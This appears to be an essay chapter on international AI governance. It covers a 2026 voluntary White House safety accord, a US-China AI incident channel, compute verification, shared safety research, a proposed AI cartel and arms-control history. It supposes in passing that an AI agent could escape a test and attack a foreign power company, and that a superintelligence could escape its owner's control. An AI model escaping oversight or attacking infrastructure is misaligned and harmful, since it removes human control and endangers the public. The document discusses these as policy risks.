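On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including systems far weaker than the superintelligence discussed here. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main commitments as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

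The Accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In December the White House added deadlines. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Audits might catch the kind of carelessness that preceded the Hugging Face attack, but the commitments don't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

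Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days before the companies signed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes a summit with few breakthroughs and notes that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

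A communication channel can make an inadvertent war less likely without changing who is ahead, so it largely avoids the trade-off. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing took it for an act of war. But a channel only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

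### A verified international limit

If every country slowed down together, none would fall behind by being careful. Barnett and Scher favour building the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide, then halting it until researchers know how to continue safely, which could take decades. They rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under a halt, and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium. They say a halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits.

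These ratings assume that the halt works. A limit would reduce the danger of a power shift only while everyone obeyed it. The chips would still exist, so a country that broke the limit could move quickly, and the others might have let their own programmes decline. A limit would also preserve countries' relative power, so China might refuse to stay behind the United States, and the United States would probably refuse to wait for China to catch up.

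The parties would also have to detect cheating. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear enrichment plant, which has few other uses. But military and civilian AI often run on the same chips and may be the same model. To check what a data centre is doing, inspectors might have to see a company's trade secrets or an army's plans, and a government could reasonably fear that its rival would use what the inspectors learned. With less access, the inspectors might miss a violation.

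Computing power is easier to check than software. Suppose a country hides 1,000 H100 chips and wants to repeat the training of GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, but in practice might manage 40% of that. In a year, the hidden chips would do about

1,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

The chips would need about 19 months to train the model. If inspectors could find any cluster much larger than this, anyone who cheated would make slow progress. But if better algorithms made training ten times more efficient, the same chips would need only two months. An agreement that lasted for decades would have to keep lowering its limit on computing power or also restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor.

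Inspectors are also less likely to catch a secret project if it takes less time. If they have a 50% chance of discovering it each year, a three-year project has a 12.5% chance of escaping notice, while a six-month project has about a 71% chance. Verification is therefore weakest in an intelligence explosion, when cheating would take less time and gain the most. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were well before the explosion began.

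The think tank IFP recommended in August 2026 that the United States start preparing verification measures in its AI dialogue with China. Preparing them would not commit either country to slowing down, but it would make a later agreement less dependent on trust. Better chip tracking could also help enforce export controls, so the preparation is useful even to people who do not want a treaty.

### Sharing safety research

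IFP also wants national AI institutes to cooperate on verification and on guidelines for automated AI research. The United States has tried to help a rival avoid accidents before. In 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel publicly described American safeguards against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, shared research could lower the chance of an AI disaster. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is three months ahead but needs ten extra months to make its AI completely safe faces a 70% chance of disaster. If shared research cuts the extra time to five months, the safety level rises from 0.3 (3 ÷ 10) to 0.6 (3 ÷ 5), and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

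Methods that make an AI reliably follow instructions also make it a better product and a better weapon. If sharing them helped the follower catch up by a month, the leader's safety level would still improve, to 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. If the follower caught up by two months, the level would fall to 0.2. Governments therefore have to choose what to share. Accident reports and tests for dangerous behaviour probably help a rival less than training methods do.

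Safer AI could also encourage countries to race. In Abraham and colleagues' example, safety research that cuts the payoff lost to the danger from 30 to 10 turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would then race and get 50 each, which is more than the 30 from racing without the research but less than the 60 from both holding back. Shared safety research would lower the danger of accidents most reliably if the countries were going to race anyway.

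### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting all AI. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards that separate military systems from civilian ones. For example, military AI might have to carry a verifiable watermark or run on distinct hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for approved systems or exclude other suppliers, and could help with the cost of meeting the standards.

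The cartel would work best at preventing countries from misreading each other's intentions. If China could tell that a new American data centre was for commercial use, it would have less reason to fear an imminent bid for domination. But armed forces already blur the distinction between commercial and military use, as American commanders did when they used Claude in the war with Iran. A country that could switch civilian models to military work within a day would gain little by labelling the rest.

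The distinction also does little to prevent loss of control, because a civilian superintelligence could escape as easily as a military one. The cartel could require safety measures for both, but members would then have to inspect the systems that Vaynman and Volpe want to spare from intrusive monitoring. The cartel might also widen the gap between countries that make AI and those that buy it. Members could use safety standards to keep out competitors, so a country outside the cartel would struggle to tell whether a rule was meant to protect the public or the members' profits.

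### Does a shared danger make rivals cooperate?

Rivals have a common interest in avoiding a danger to everyone, but they have often failed to act on it. In his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that rivalry between great powers is why states so often fail to treat threats to humanity as more urgent than threats from each other. Leaders may accept that a weapon endangers everyone and still conclude that their own country must have it first.

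The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed when each side asked the other to accept a period of weakness. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to the plan's inspections. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

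Rivals agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972. The United States had already given up its own programme, which President Nixon's advisers thought added little to nuclear weapons. But the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history while a party to it. This is discouraging for AI, because a shared danger and a signed treaty did not prevent cheating even on a weapon that the United States considered hardly worth having.

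Cooperation to protect the ozone layer went much better. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out most of the chemicals destroying it. Industry had found substitutes, and a country that stopped using the old chemicals did not become weaker than its neighbours. AI is closer to the nuclear case, unless governments come to think that a superintelligence would probably escape its owner's control and so be worth much less to them as a weapon.

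Matthew Rendall's *Nuclear War as a Predictable Surprise* (2022) explains why governments may neglect even a danger they recognise. Nuclear deterrence brings benefits now, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5% a year, it would be about 5% over a decade but 63% over two centuries. Each government could reasonably expect to leave office before the disaster and hand the problem to the next one.

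Advanced AI shortens this timetable. If loss of control could happen within a few years, the leaders who take the risk and their children might suffer the consequences. That should make leaders more careful than they have been with nuclear weapons. But the rewards of AI also come early, and an official who expects a rival to win next year may worry less about an accident the year after.

A frightening event that people survive can change this calculation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The attack on Hugging Face had a smaller effect. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, but two months after the attack, Trump and Xi agreed only on a way to talk about any future incident.
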